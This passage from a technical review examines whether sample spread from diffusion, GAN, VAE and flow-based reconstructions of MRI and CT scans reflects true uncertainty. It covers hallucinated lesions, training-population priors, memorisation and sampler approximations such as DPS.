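Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, demonstrated both errors by changing only the training set. Using synthetic images, they trained networks to translate one type of brain MRI, FLAIR, into another, T1-weighted. They trained 11 versions of each of three kinds of network, varying the share of tumour cases among the T1 images from 0% to 100%. They ran all 33 on 300 held-out slices, 53% of which contained tumours, and judged the results with an automatic classifier that was 80% accurate.

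For CycleGAN, an adversarial network trained on unpaired images, the share of outputs with tumours rose with the share of training images that had them. When trained on no tumours, it removed them from images of patients who had them, and when trained only on tumours, it added them to images of healthy brains. A network trained on matched pairs to minimise pixel error was much less sensitive to the share of tumours in training, but it also failed on tumours when its training set contained none. Cohen and colleagues call their example a caricature. Each network produced a single output per input, so the experiment tested how the training set affects the reconstruction, not the spread.

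Tricard and colleagues tested modern samplers on real tumours. They trained their models only on tumour-free brain slices, then simulated MRI scans that kept 64 of 256 lines of k-space. The test set had 661 slices with tumours and 701 without, from 60 patients. Eight samplers, based on diffusion or a related method called flow matching, each drew 16 images per slice.

The mean images retained 89–93% of the tumours' contrast even though such tumours were absent from the training set, because the scanner had measured most of what made them visible. The prior had more influence when the data were weaker or the sampler used them less directly. When Tricard and colleagues raised the noise to eight times its normal level, the four samplers they tested retained only 72–84%. In sparse-view CT with artificial lesions, two models that received the measurement only as a network input retained 61–62%,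 while four that also corrected their samples against the measured data retained 72–85%.

The spread was less reliable than the contrast. Intervals computed from the draws should have contained 90% of the true pixel values, but they contained 73% on average inside the CT lesions and only 28% inside lesions in simulated breast scans by photoacoustic tomography, which records sound produced by light pulses. In MRI, some samplers were also overconfident about components that the scanner had measured well, in both healthy and diseased tissue, which suggests that the sampling algorithm contributed to the problem along with the training population.

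Tricard and colleagues' remedy is selective anchoring, which takes the well-measured components directly from the recording and uses the model to generate only the rest. If the forward operator and the Gaussian noise level are correct, the intervals for the anchored components have the right coverage over repeated scans of the same patient, regardless of the training population. In the version that gives each draw its own simulated measurement noise, average coverage inside lesions rose to 88% in CT and 68% in the photoacoustic scans. This was still too low, partly because each pixel also contains components that the model generates. At a threshold that allowed one false mark per four slices, a detector based on the MRI draws found only 10% of tumours 11–23 mm across with anchoring, compared with 7% without it.

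Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Detail*, looked for pathology that ordinary draws omit. They started from a reconstructed knee scan and altered it to look as different as possible to a network trained to detect pathology. After each change, they restored the recorded k-space values, so the altered image still fitted the data. For each scan, they compared the original reconstruction and two altered versions with a set of three ordinary reconstructions. They did this for several methods, including two diffusion samplers. A separate detector, standing in for a radiologist, found more of the annotated pathologies in the sets with altered images, and its average precision did not fall.

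The data therefore allowed pathologies that the ordinary draws did not show. The samplers' posteriors may still have been correct, because if a lesion has a 2% posterior probability, three draws from a correct posterior will all omit it about 94% of the time. The altered images show what the scan cannot exclude, but they are not random samples, so the share that contains a lesion is not the lesion's probability.

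Iagaru and colleagues propose a simpler way to check whether a patient could have a suspected lesion. A radiologist takes such a lesion from another image, keeps only its null-space part and blends that into the reconstruction. If the result looks realistic, the patient could have the lesion even if the draws agree closely.

How often a diffusion model adds or removes structure depends on the scan and the population. In *Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI* (2025), readers compared diffusion reconstructions of newborns' scans with the fully sampled images. The model rarely removed structure, but it added slight structure in a small percentage of cases. This suggests that gross errors are uncommon, although the study simulated the undersampling and did not compare diagnoses. The added structure becomes obvious when the scans differ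 more from the training data. *Bayesian model selection and misspecification testing in imaging inverse problems* (2025) applied a diffusion model trained on brain scans to knee scans, and the reconstructed knees often contained folds like those on the brain's surface.

### Does the spread widen on unfamiliar inputs?

Even when these errors occur, the spread map could still reveal them, because a model's samples may vary more for a patient unlike those in its training data. There is some evidence for this.

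In *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict an interval around the value of every pixel in a reconstruction. They blurred the maps of interval width and actual error to suppress pixel noise, and the correlation between the two then averaged 0.91 on brain scans with 4-fold acceleration. The intervals were wider at several real lesions, and markedly wider around a bright artificial lesion of a kind absent from the training data.

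These widths are not sample spread, however, because the network learned them by comparing reconstructions with fully sampled scans, and drawing samples from a generative model involves no such comparison. The network also takes the finished reconstruction as its input, so a lesion that left no trace there cannot widen the interval. Giannakopoulos and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when the reconstruction is confidently wrong.

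In *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, Kim and Fridovich-Keil (2025) tested a different kind of variation, between reconstructions from separate scans of the same image. They trained a prior only on handwritten zeros and used it to reconstruct all ten digits from simulated CT scans. For each of 100 test images, they simulated ten scans with random projections and computed the standard deviation across the ten reconstructions. The standard deviation was higher for digits absent from the training data than for zeros, especially with 11 projection angles, the fewest they tried.

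Their method changes the measurements, not the random noise of a generative model. They chose it partly because they expect posterior draws to reflect limited measurements but not a mismatch between the prior and the patient. The digits are a toy problem, and the result supports checking a reconstruction's stability more than treating the ordinary spread map as a warning.

In *Active Diffusion-Based Inference for Ill-Posed Inverse Problems under Incomplete Priors*, Xu, Sato and Li (2026) make the strongest claim for ordinary spread. They argue that if the true answer lies outside the training range, the learned posterior "necessarily exhibits inflated uncertainty". Later in the paper, they concede that a diffusion model may extrapolate overconfidently and produce a narrow posterior.

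The concession is correct, and exact Bayesian inference can behave the same way. In a Gaussian model, the recording changes the posterior mean but not the posterior variance. In the two-variable example with noise, the posterior variance of a is 0.2 whether the recording is a typical 0 or an extremely abnormal 50.

In Xu and colleagues' test problem, the unknown is a point in the plane, and the device records its squared distance from the origin with noise of standard deviation 0.1. All the training points have a squared distance of at most 4, but the test recording is 25, so the true point lies outside the training range. An exact posterior based on the training population has no probability outside the training disc, so it concentrates at the disc's edge, where the squared distance is closest to 25. The posterior standard deviation of the squared distance is then about 0.0005, roughly 200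 times smaller than the 0.1 for a recording well inside the range.

If the spread widens on an input unlike the training data, the cause is how the network extrapolates. Training did not constrain the network's output for that input, so different noise vectors may produce very different images. They may just as well all produce the same wrong image, depending on the architecture and chance differences in training.

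Xu and colleagues therefore rely on disagreement between networks. They trained four diffusion models from different random starting points and measured the average distance between their sets of draws. The distance was 0.12 for a recording within the training range and 3.00 for the recording of 25. After they added simulated training cases in the region that the draws suggested, the second distance fell to 0.19, and all four models gave the right answer.

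This is good evidence that an ensemble can detect a recording unlike any in training. A shift confined to the null space is harder to detect. Kim and Fridovich-Keil point out that networks with the same training data can all fail in the same way. In the two-variable example, ten networks trained on the same cohort would all learn the correlation of 0.99 and produce a spread of 0.14.

Other methods check whether the recording conflicts with the prior. In *KLIP*, Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil (2026) estimate how far the recording moves the posterior from the prior with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In their Gaussian example, this divergence grows with the square of the recording while the posterior variance stays constant. The divergence can therefore reveal an abnormality that the spread does not reflect.

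Small lesions are hard to detect even with this method. Kheirandish and colleagues trained a diffusion model on abdominal CT scans of prospective liver donors, whose livers were healthy. They added realistic synthetic tumours to 100 test images and simulated scans from 24 angles. In random pairs of one tumour image and one healthy image, the divergence of the whole image was higher for the tumour image only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The tumour changes few pixels, and ordinary variation in the rest of the image hides its effect on the total. Restricting the calculation to small blocks and to one part of the diffusion process raised the figure to 78%.

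Coarser shifts are easier to detect. *Bayesian model selection and misspecification testing in imaging inverse problems* derives two noisy versions of one recording and examines the model's draws for both. The resulting tests separated brain scans from knee scans very well at 4-fold and 8-fold acceleration. *Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models* (2025) estimates the size of a shift from corrupted measurements alone, but the estimate compares two diffusion models, one of them trained on data from the shifted population, and a clinic seeing a disease for the first time has no such model.

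The simplest check is to pass the reconstruction through the forward operator and compare the result with the recording. Demircan-Tureyen, Lucka and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Exploring Out-of-distribution Detection for Sparse-view Computed Tomography with Diffusion Models*, found that this can work for sparse-view CT, but that a model conditioned on the measurements sometimes reconstructs unfamiliar images well enough that the check misses them. Missing them does no harm if the reconstruction is accurate everywhere, but a good fit to the recording does not show that it is accurate in the null space.

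All of these detectors can detect a shift only if it affects the recording. Kim and Fridovich-Keil acknowledge that their method cannot detect an unfamiliar part of an image that does not contribute to the measurements. In the two-variable example, no function of the recordings can distinguish the clinic from the training cohort, because the recordings have the same distribution in both. The absence of a detected shift is therefore weak evidence that the null-space spread is right.

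### Every posterior depends on a prior

A Bayesian could object that no method can avoid this criticism, because every posterior depends on a prior, and without one the possible values of b would be unlimited. The 2% probability of a lesion is also correct for patients from the training population. A radiologist who has rarely seen a disease will likewise need stronger evidence to diagnose it.

A spread map shows how uncertain the image would be if the patient were a random member of the training population with this recording. Reading it as the uncertainty for a patient in a particular clinic assumes that the clinic's patients resemble the training population, at least in how the parts of the image that the recording determines relate to the parts it doesn't.

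A common defense of priors, that enough data will overwhelm them, holds only for what the device measures. Repeated noisy measurements of a will bring people with very different priors for a to the same answer. But those measurements will never settle a disagreement about the correlation between a and b, so the prior keeps its full influence in the null space.

A known difference in prevalence is easier to correct. In the lesion example, the prior odds are 111 times higher at the clinic (1:9) than in the training population (1:999). Multiplying the model's posterior odds of 20:999 by 111 gives 20:9, the correct 69%. This works if the lesion looks the same in both populations and affects the recording in the same way. It also requires estimating the model's 2% posterior probability from its draws. If 20 draws contain no lesion, the estimate is zero and remains zero after the correction. Reweighting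 also can't recover a type of lesion that was absent from training.

The effect of an explicit prior is also easier to test than that of a learned one. In the two-variable example, changing 0.99 to 0.8 raises the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.60. A diffusion model has no such number to change, so the nearest equivalent is to retrain it on a different cohort and compare the maps. A large difference would show that the spread depends heavily on the training cohort, but a small one would be less informative if both cohorts lacked the same kinds of patient.

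Tricard and colleagues' anchored components show that the dependence on a prior varies. Where the measurement is precise, the physics and the noise level alone can determine an interval. For the remaining components, a clinic can test the premise only with reference images of its own patients that contain what the fast scan leaves out, such as fully sampled MRI scans. Those patients must include people with the relevant diseases, because scans of a hundred healthy volunteers could confirm the spread for healthy anatomy but leave the spread around a tumour untested.

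## How finite training data and the training method distort the spread

Even if the training population matches the clinic's, a network has to learn the width of the posterior from examples, and a set of scans contains little direct evidence about it. Each training patient contributes one recording and one true image. A recording consists of thousands of noisy numbers, so no two patients have exactly the same one. The training set therefore contains only one image for each recording, which is not enough to estimate a variance.

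A network can learn spread only by treating similar recordings as if they were the same. It learns too little spread if it distinguishes recordings too finely, and too much if it groups too many together. Recent experiments have found both errors.

### Why the training loss rewards copying

During training, a conditional diffusion model receives a true image xᵢ with added noise, together with the recording yᵢ, and outputs an estimate D of the clean image. Training minimises the squared error, averaged over the n training patients and the random noise ε:

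(1/n) Σᵢ E‖D(xᵢ + σε, yᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

A sufficiently flexible network can reduce the training loss to zero by ignoring the noisy image and returning the training image xᵢ whenever it sees the paired scan yᵢ. Every random seed then produces xᵢ, so the spread at yᵢ is zero however ambiguous the scan is. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, derive this from the fact that the training data contain only one image for yᵢ.

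If we average the same loss over the whole population instead of n patients, its minimiser is E[x | x + σε, y], the mean of all images compatible with both the noisy image and the recording. A diffusion model with this denoiser at every noise level draws from the true posterior, but the denoiser's loss is not zero. In the two-variable example, suppose the device records a exactly, so b has a remaining variance of 0.36. If we add noise of variance 0.36 to b, the best possible denoiser has an expected squared error of 1/(1/0.36 + 1/0.36) = 0.18. A network that copies its training images has an error of 0 on them, but its average error on new patients is at least 0.18. A growing gap between the training loss and the loss on held-out patients is therefore a sign of copying.

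Normalizing flows have the same problem in a different form. Their training maximises the density at xᵢ, which grows without limit as the distribution around xᵢ narrows.

A plug-and-play sampler's network trains on images alone, without paired measurements. The optimal denoiser for a finite set of images still memorises them, as Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) explain in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, but different seeds lead to different training images. This variety disappears when sampling is conditioned on a measurement. *On the role of memorization in learned priors for geophysical inverse problems* (2026) works this out for a prior made of narrow Gaussians centred on the training images. The posterior is then a weighted mixture of those images, each shifted slightly towards the data, with weights that depend on how well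 each image fits the data. In high dimensions, nearly all the weight goes to one image.

The weights can be extreme. Suppose a scan has 10,000 measurements, and two memorised images fit them with mean squared errors of 4.0 and 4.1 times the noise variance. Neither image fits well, but the likelihood of the first is e⁵⁰⁰ times higher, because 10,000 × 0.1/2 = 500. Practically every exact posterior draw would therefore show the first image.

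### What limits copying in practice

Real networks often produce new images, so something stops them from reaching the minimum of the training loss. Hunt and colleagues attribute this to restricted information. Their model computes each pixel from only a small patch of the noisy image, by inferring which training image the patch came from. Many training images contain similar patches, so the model blends them into a new image. It memorises when the information in the patch exceeds the natural logarithm of the number of training images, which is 6.9 for a thousand images. The model closely predicted the individual outputs of real networks trained on small photographs for about 10 to 30 epochs (passes through the training data), but was less accurate after longer training. Stopping early and using more training images therefore both help to limit memorisation.

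A measurement weakens this protection because it also helps to identify the training case. *Posterior Information Dynamics of Diffusion Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) divides the information needed to single out one of n training images into a part that the measurement supplies and a remainder that denoising must resolve. If a measurement leaves ten of a thousand images equally plausible, it supplies 4.6 of the 6.9 nats needed and leaves 2.3. A detailed measurement usually leaves only one plausible image, so the remainder is zero. Consistent with this, Kim and Lee found that more informative measurements lead to memorization in smaller networks. This is a concern for medical scans, which are usually far more informative than a class label or a caption.

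Most evidence on memorisation from medical data comes from privacy research on models that synthesise images. Dar and colleagues found that diffusion models for CT, MRI and X-ray had memorised about 37% of patient scans, according to *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026). *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) cites an earlier study in which models leaked 59% of a small angiography data set and 33% of a larger set of knee MRI scans. Dar and colleagues also found that smaller networks memorise less patient data, which *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Synthetic Brain MRI in Alzheimer’s Disease* gives as a reason for its compact design. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) concludes from recent work that memorisation depends jointly on the training data, the architecture and the optimisation.

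These studies counted copies and did not measure posterior spread, so their percentages cannot be used to estimate how much too narrow a spread map would be. The studies do show that a memorised prior is a realistic risk with data sets the size of many medical ones. The risk can be small when there is enough data and the distribution is simple, as in Guo and colleagues' Gaussian simulation.

### Better means with less spread

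In a clinic, recordings come from new patients who are not in the training set. Kim and Lee tested whether a network that copies its training images still gives a sensible spread for new recordings. They used Gaussian data with a known true posterior and a network with a fixed random first layer, so only the output weights needed training. They then widened the network while keeping the amount of data fixed.

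Beyond a certain width, the network's estimate of the posterior mean kept improving while its spread fell below the true value. In the limit of infinite width, the spread was zero and the mean was as accurate as that of ridge regression, a standard linear method. Kim and Lee call this "malign generalization". It happens because the correct answer for a training recording is xᵢ whatever the noise pattern, so the network learns to ignore the noisy image. In their model, it also ignores the noisy image for new recordings. The random seed can affect the result only through that image, so the draws become nearly identical.

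Kim and Lee found the same pattern in U-Nets, the most common architecture in image reconstruction. They trained the networks on 32,768 small photographs of faces to remove noise or sharpen blurred images. As the networks grew wider, the variance among draws for new inputs fell, and after a mild peak, the error of their mean fell too. In all settings but one, fewer than 0.2% of these draws were copies, which Kim and Lee define as images whose nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. A search for copied training images would therefore not have revealed the problem.

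The photographs had only 32 × 32 pixels. Each input also had just one true image, as with a scan, so Kim and Lee could show that the spread was below the true value only for the Gaussian data. Even so, the result is a warning that a medical imaging group that chooses the network with the most accurate mean image, which is reasonable if the mean is the reconstruction, may be choosing the one with the least spread.

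### How GANs and VAEs lose their spread

A conditional GAN can ignore its random input vector z. Its discriminator compares real pairs (x, y) with generated ones, so a generator that returns xᵢ for each yᵢ reproduces the real pairs exactly without using z.

More data doesn't necessarily fix this. Two recordings may differ only in their noise, and a generator can use these tiny differences in place of the random input z, producing a different plausible image for each recording. Across patients, its images would vary as much as real ones, and a discriminator that can't resolve the tiny differences wouldn't detect the problem. But y is fixed for any one patient, so redrawing z changes nothing and the spread map is blank. This is a severe form of mode collapse, in which a GAN produces only a few of the possible outputs. The older GAN in Bendel and colleagues' comparison behaved this way, gaining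 only 0.03 dB when they averaged its draws.

Adding a penalty on pixel error makes the collapse worse. For draws with variance s² and the correct mean, the expected squared error of an average of P draws is v + s²/P, where v is the true posterior variance. This error is smallest when s is zero.

Jonas Adler and Ozan Öktem addressed the problem in *Deep Bayesian Inversion* (2018), an early use of conditional GANs to sample posteriors in low-dose CT. Their discriminator receives two images for each recording, either one real and one generated or both generated. If the generator ignores z, the two generated images are identical, so the discriminator can recognise the pair as generated. This method fails if the generator has memorised the training set, because the real and generated images are then identical too.

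Bendel, Ahmad and Schniter's regularized GAN instead pays the generator directly for spread. It penalises the absolute error of an average of P draws and subtracts a multiple β of their standard deviation. For a Gaussian pixel with the correct mean, this part of the loss is

√(2/π) · √(v + s²/P) − βs

The minimum is at s² = v, the correct spread, if β = √(2/(πP(P + 1))), or about 0.33 for two draws. Replacing absolute error with squared error and rewarding variance would make the loss v + s²/P − βs², and the best s would then be either zero or infinite. Real posteriors are not Gaussian, which is one reason to tune β on validation patients, as they did.

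A variational autoencoder loses spread in another way. Its decoder outputs a mean image, and the true image is modeled as this mean plus independent noise at each pixel. In the two-variable example, let the decoder's mean for b be 0.8a + wz, where the random code z has variance 1, and let the pixel noise have variance τ². The model's total variance for b given a is w² + τ², and training matches this total to the true variance, 0.36. If the designer has fixed τ² at 0.25, the best w², which is the variance of the decoder's mean for a given a, is 0.11.

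Most software shows the decoder's mean images without the pixel noise, because adding it would make them grainy. Without the noise, the spread map would show √0.11 = 0.33 instead of 0.60. If τ² is 0.36 or more, the best w is zero and the decoder ignores z, an outcome called posterior collapse. If training also chooses τ², every split of the variance between w² and τ² fits b equally well, so the data don't favour putting it in w², where the map would show it.

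### Why accurate single draws reward a narrow spread

Many papers compare generative models by the accuracy of individual draws, usually with peak signal-to-noise ratio. For a true image x and draws x̃ from a model,

E‖x̃ − x‖² = ‖E[x̃] − x‖² + Var(x̃)

so the expected squared error of a draw is the squared error of the model's mean plus the total variance of its draws. Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, point out that a model can therefore improve its score by collapsing its variance, without improving its mean at all.

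Comparing models by the error of single draws can be misleading, as the two-variable example shows. If a is known exactly, a model with the correct posterior for b has an expected squared error of 0.36 for its mean and 0.72 for its draws. A second model, whose mean differs from the correct one by 0.45 and whose draws are all identical, has an error of 0.36 + 0.45² ≈ 0.56 for both. The second model has the lower single-draw error, even though its mean is less accurate and its spread map is zero everywhere.

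This also happens with real scans. Remy and colleagues trained a conditional diffusion model on knee MRI with 4-fold undersampling, then continued training it with several losses. The table compares three of them.

| Continued training | Accuracy of the mean of 32 draws | Accuracy of a single draw | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual denoising loss | 37.5 dB | 35.4 dB | 0.028 |
| Added energy score | 37.8 dB | 34.7 dB | 0.032 |
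| Added coverage loss | 36.7 dB | 33.5 dB | 0.044 |

Training with the energy score gave a more accurate mean than training with the usual loss, but less accurate single draws, so choosing between them by single draws would have meant rejecting the better reconstruction. By the identity for an ideal model, the mean of 32 draws should be 2.9 dB better than a single draw. The gap was 2.1 dB with the usual loss, which suggests too little spread. It was 3.1 and 3.2 dB with the other two losses.

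The energy score is one of the remedies that followed the regularized GAN. For a model's draws x̃ and x̃′ and a true image x, it is

2E‖x̃ − x‖ − E‖x̃ − x̃′‖

The first term penalises draws far from the truth, and the second rewards draws that differ from each other. The score's population average is lowest only if the model's distribution equals the true posterior. Its one-dimensional version, the continuous ranked probability score, is easy to apply to each pixel separately, but then it does not constrain how pixels vary together.

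Remy and colleagues explain why training with such a score may still give the wrong spread. The guarantee applies to the best possible model with unlimited data, but training follows noisy gradients and may stop at a worse solution. In their Gaussian example, when the model's mean was wrong, the energy score hardly changed with the spread, so it provided little signal for correcting the spread.

The energy score is also limited by having only one truth per recording. A network that copies xᵢ scores exactly zero on the training set, the lowest possible value. The regularized GAN's penalty has the same weakness. Remy and colleagues' coverage loss is different because it pools patients, which can show that the average width is wrong even though no single patient reveals the correct width. It ranks each true image among the model's draws by distance from a reference point and requires the ranks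 to be evenly distributed across patients. A copying network gives every training truth the same rank, so the loss penalises it.

### When underfitting makes the spread too wide

*Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (Sharma, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite error, in which samples vary more than the true conditional distribution does. The paper studies flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns the velocity that carries random noise to data. The excess spread appeared when the network had not yet learned how the answer depends on its input, even in problems with almost no randomness.

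The cause is smoothing. Neural networks learn broad trends before fine detail, so early in training they respond in the same way to inputs that are close together. An ordinary regression network in this state returns the average of the neighbouring answers. A flow model returns a random one of them. Its learned distribution at input c is a mixture of the true distributions at neighbouring inputs c′, and the law of total variance gives

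learned variance at c = average true variance at c′ + variance of the true means at c′

The second term is the excess. It looks like ambiguity in the draws, although more training or data would remove it.

Sharma and colleagues prove that, if the smoothing has a certain symmetric form, the excess variance averaged over all inputs is at least as large as the average squared bias of the model's mean. Suppose two equally common recordings each determine a pixel's value exactly, 0 for one and 10 for the other. If the network draws the right value three-quarters of the time and the other value otherwise, its mean is off by 2.5 for each recording, a squared bias of 6.25. Its variance, all of it excess, is 100 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 18.75, three times as large. If the network can't tell the recordings apart, the variance and the squared bias are both 25, so the spread equals the error of the mean.

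The theorem holds only on average, which matters most for unusual patients. Suppose a network can't distinguish ten equally common recordings. Nine come from healthy patients with a pixel value of 0, and one comes from a patient with a lesion and a value of 100. For all ten, the mean is 10 and the spread is 30. The error is 10 for each healthy patient, a third of the spread, and 90 for the patient with the lesion, three times the spread. The average squared error is (9 × 10² + 90²)/10 = 900, which equals the square of the spread.

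Sharma and colleagues smoothed the model by stopping training early, penalising outputs that change rapidly with the input, or replacing the network with kernel ridge regression, a classical smoothing method. With each method, the average variance fell steadily as they reduced the smoothing. Across several test functions, methods and smoothing levels, the correlation between average excess variance and average squared bias was 0.85.

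They then measured the marginal coverage of nominal 75%, 90% and 95% intervals or regions in three applications: predicting the returns of simulated robots, the response of single cells to drugs or genetic changes, and the actions of a robot that pushes a block. On held-out cases, coverage was close to or above the nominal level until the training and validation losses diverged, and then it dropped. On the training cases, it stayed at or above the nominal level throughout. A network that copies its training answers always has the right one among its draws, so good coverage on training cases is no evidence that the spread is right.

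If this carried over to medical imaging, stopping training early would give spread maps with roughly correct marginal coverage and require no extra computation. There are several reasons to doubt that it would. The outputs in these applications were single numbers or vectors of at most 100 components, whereas an MRI slice has around 100,000 pixels. The robot-return data sets had 200,000 examples each, about 200 times as many as *DiffSOS* had, and networks overfit sooner on smaller sets. The main synthetic experiments drew new data at every training step, so the network could not memorise anything.

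This mechanism also explains only part of the problem in imaging. Smoothing adds variation because the network doesn't distinguish well between neighbouring recordings. It can therefore only mix answers that occur in the training data, and it cannot supply null-space variation that a homogeneous cohort lacks. It also doesn't apply directly to plug-and-play samplers, whose networks never learn how images depend on recordings. Remy and colleagues found that the pretrained conditional diffusion models were overconfident in all three of their imaging problems, although they had stopped training when the validation loss no longer improved.

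Both errors can occur in the same network. Early in training, the spread is too wide because the network does not yet distinguish recordings that it should. Later, the spread can become too narrow because the network treats every training recording as unique. The average spread may be right at some point in between, but it can hide both errors if the network has already overfitted common anatomy and still smooths over rare structures.

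### What an ensemble adds

Sample spread with fixed weights leaves out model uncertainty, which an ensemble can estimate from the variance between its networks' means. Each mean should average enough draws, because it also varies by chance. If each network's draws have variance 1 and each mean averages ten of them, the means of identical networks would still have a variance of 0.1, which one should subtract from the estimate. The number of networks is harder to increase than the number of draws, because each additional network requires a full training run. With five networks, the estimated standard deviation between them has a relative error of about 35%, assuming roughly Gaussian differences.

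Methods that need less computation approximate the range of plausible weights around a single trained network. Gupta and colleagues review several. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, tends to mix model uncertainty with ordinary sampling variation. A Laplace approximation treats the plausible weights as a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained ones, with a width that depends on how sharply the training loss rises around them. The full calculation is too large for a modern network, so researchers often apply it only to the last layer, which misses uncertainty from earlier layers. Gupta and colleagues instead use a random subset of weights from all layers. They hold the sampling noise fixed and track how a small change in the weights would alter the image at each diffusion step. They tested this on synthetic time series, so its value for medical images is unknown.

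All of these methods measure only how much plausible networks differ. The error of network j's mean can be written as c + dⱼ, where c is the error common to all the networks and dⱼ is network j's own deviation. The disagreement between networks estimates the variance of dⱼ and does not depend on c, however many networks one trains.

In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks, each predicting a mean and a variance, on a function that was the sum of a slow wave and a fast one. At the point they examined, the ensemble's mean had a squared bias of 0.45. The fast wave has a variance of 0.5, so the ensemble had missed nearly all of it. Its predicted variance grew to account for the missing wave, but the ensemble centred this spread on the wrong mean. The flow model instead placed many of its draws near the peaks and troughs where the true values lay.

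Training the networks on different patients may not make them independent either. Hunt and colleagues trained networks of two architectures on separate halves of the same photograph collections. Early in training, networks that shared no training images produced nearly identical images from the same random noise. The networks therefore did not depend on particular training images, but their agreement does not show that they were right, because the same local smoothing predicted the outputs of both architectures.

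An ensemble of very wide networks could fail completely as an uncertainty estimate. In Kim and Lee's limit of infinite width, each network's spread vanishes and its mean becomes a regression determined by the training pairs. Networks that differ only in their random initial weights should then have the same mean, so the total variance would be zero. Resampling the training patients for each network would make the means differ somewhat, but each network's estimated posterior would still be a single point, so the ensemble's variance would omit the intrinsic ambiguity of the scan.

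## How the sampling algorithm and the scanner model change the spread

An ensemble varies the network's weights, but its members usually share one sampling algorithm and one scanner model. Either can change the spread, even if every network has learned the prior perfectly. Using spread maps as uncertainty estimates therefore also requires a sampler that draws from the learned distribution and an accurate scanner model. Plug-and-play samplers are a particular concern, because most of those tested against a known posterior had the wrong spread.

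### The likelihood of a partly noisy image

At each noise level t, a plug-and-play sampler needs the posterior score of a partly noisy image xₜ. This is the sum of the prior score, which the network supplies, and the likelihood score, ∇ log p(y | xₜ). The scanner's equation does not directly supply the likelihood score, because it gives the probability of a recording for a clean image x, and many clean images could underlie the same xₜ. The correct likelihood averages over all of them:

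p(y | xₜ) = ∫ p(y | x) p(x | xₜ) dx

The distribution p(x | xₜ) describes the clean images that could underlie xₜ. Tweedie's formula gives its mean, but the full distribution has no closed form. A sampler could estimate the integral by drawing clean images from p(x | xₜ), but it would need many draws at every step, and each draw means running the diffusion process from level t to the end.

Most samplers therefore approximate the likelihood. Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), which Chung and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces p(x | xₜ) with its mean m(xₜ), ignoring the remaining uncertainty about the clean image. If the measurement noise is Gaussian with covariance Σ, the approximate likelihood is Gaussian with mean A m(xₜ) and covariance Σ.

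Two later methods, ΠGDM and TMPD, replace p(x | xₜ) with a Gaussian of covariance C, so the covariance of the likelihood becomes Σ + ACAᵀ. This formula holds only for linear operators and Gaussian noise. In ΠGDM, C is a multiple of the identity matrix, chosen in advance for each noise level. TMPD computes the actual covariance from the derivative of the denoised estimate.

The visible unknown a from the two-variable example shows what the missing term does. Its prior variance is 1 and the measurement noise has variance 0.25. When the diffusion noise also has variance 1, the clean value still has a variance of 0.5 given xₜ, so the correct variance of y is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. DPS uses 0.25, which makes the pull towards the data three times too strong. The error vanishes as the diffusion noise falls to zero, but by then it has already narrowed the draws. Solving the reverse process with infinitely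 small steps gives these results:

| | Mean of the draws | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| True posterior | 0.80y | 0.45 |
| DPS | 0.98y | 0.35 |

DPS fits the noise in the recording and gives too narrow a spread. Averaged over patients, the root-mean-square error of the mean of its samples is 0.49, about 40% larger than the spread. TMPD is exact here because p(x | xₜ) is Gaussian when the prior is Gaussian.

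The Gaussian methods can be inaccurate when the prior has several peaks. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the measurement noise has variance 1, and the recording is 0. Almost all the posterior probability is then on 0. Let w be the probability, given xₜ, that the clean value is 10, so that C = 100w(1 − w). The pull towards 0 is C times the correct one in DPS and C/(1 + C) times the correct one in TMPD. Midway between the two values, w is 0.5 and C is 25, so DPS pulls 25 times as hard as it should, while TMPD is almost right. If a draw gets so close to 10 that w is 0.999, C is only 0.1, and both methods apply about a tenth of the correct pull. The prior then tends to carry the draw to 10, a value that is almost impossible given the recording.

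Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, observed this kind of failure in small test problems. They represented the prior by a finite set of examples, which turns the posterior at every noise level into a sum of Gaussians with known weights. This let them check a sampler at intermediate noise levels as well as at the end. They also gave the samplers the exact prior score, so no error could come from training.

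In three of Burns and Fridovich-Keil's problems, the operator was linear and the measurement was informative enough to leave the posterior with a single peak, although the prior had several. Both Gaussian methods still produced draws at prior peaks that the measurement excluded. They attribute this to too wide a spread at intermediate noise levels, which lets some draws move into regions where the prior dominates. With DPS, the mean was accurate near the end of the process, but the variance was wrong throughout. With nonlinear operators, DPS sometimes missed whole peaks of the posterior. Burns and Fridovich-Keil warn that such a sampler could produce a tumour-free image from the MRI data of a patient with a tumour, though they did not test this on scans.

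DPS users rarely apply even the formula above. Chung and colleagues replaced the factor 1/σ², where σ² is the noise variance, with ζ/‖y − A m(xₜ)‖, where ζ is a constant that the user tunes. The noise variance no longer appears, so specifying a noisier scanner would not change the draws unless the user also changed ζ. Blumenthal and colleagues found that the best ζ for brain MRI depended on the noise level and the undersampling, and that a value tuned for the wrong noise level made the reconstruction much worse. Users normally tune ζ for image accuracy, which does not guarantee the right spread.

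### Nine samplers and a known answer

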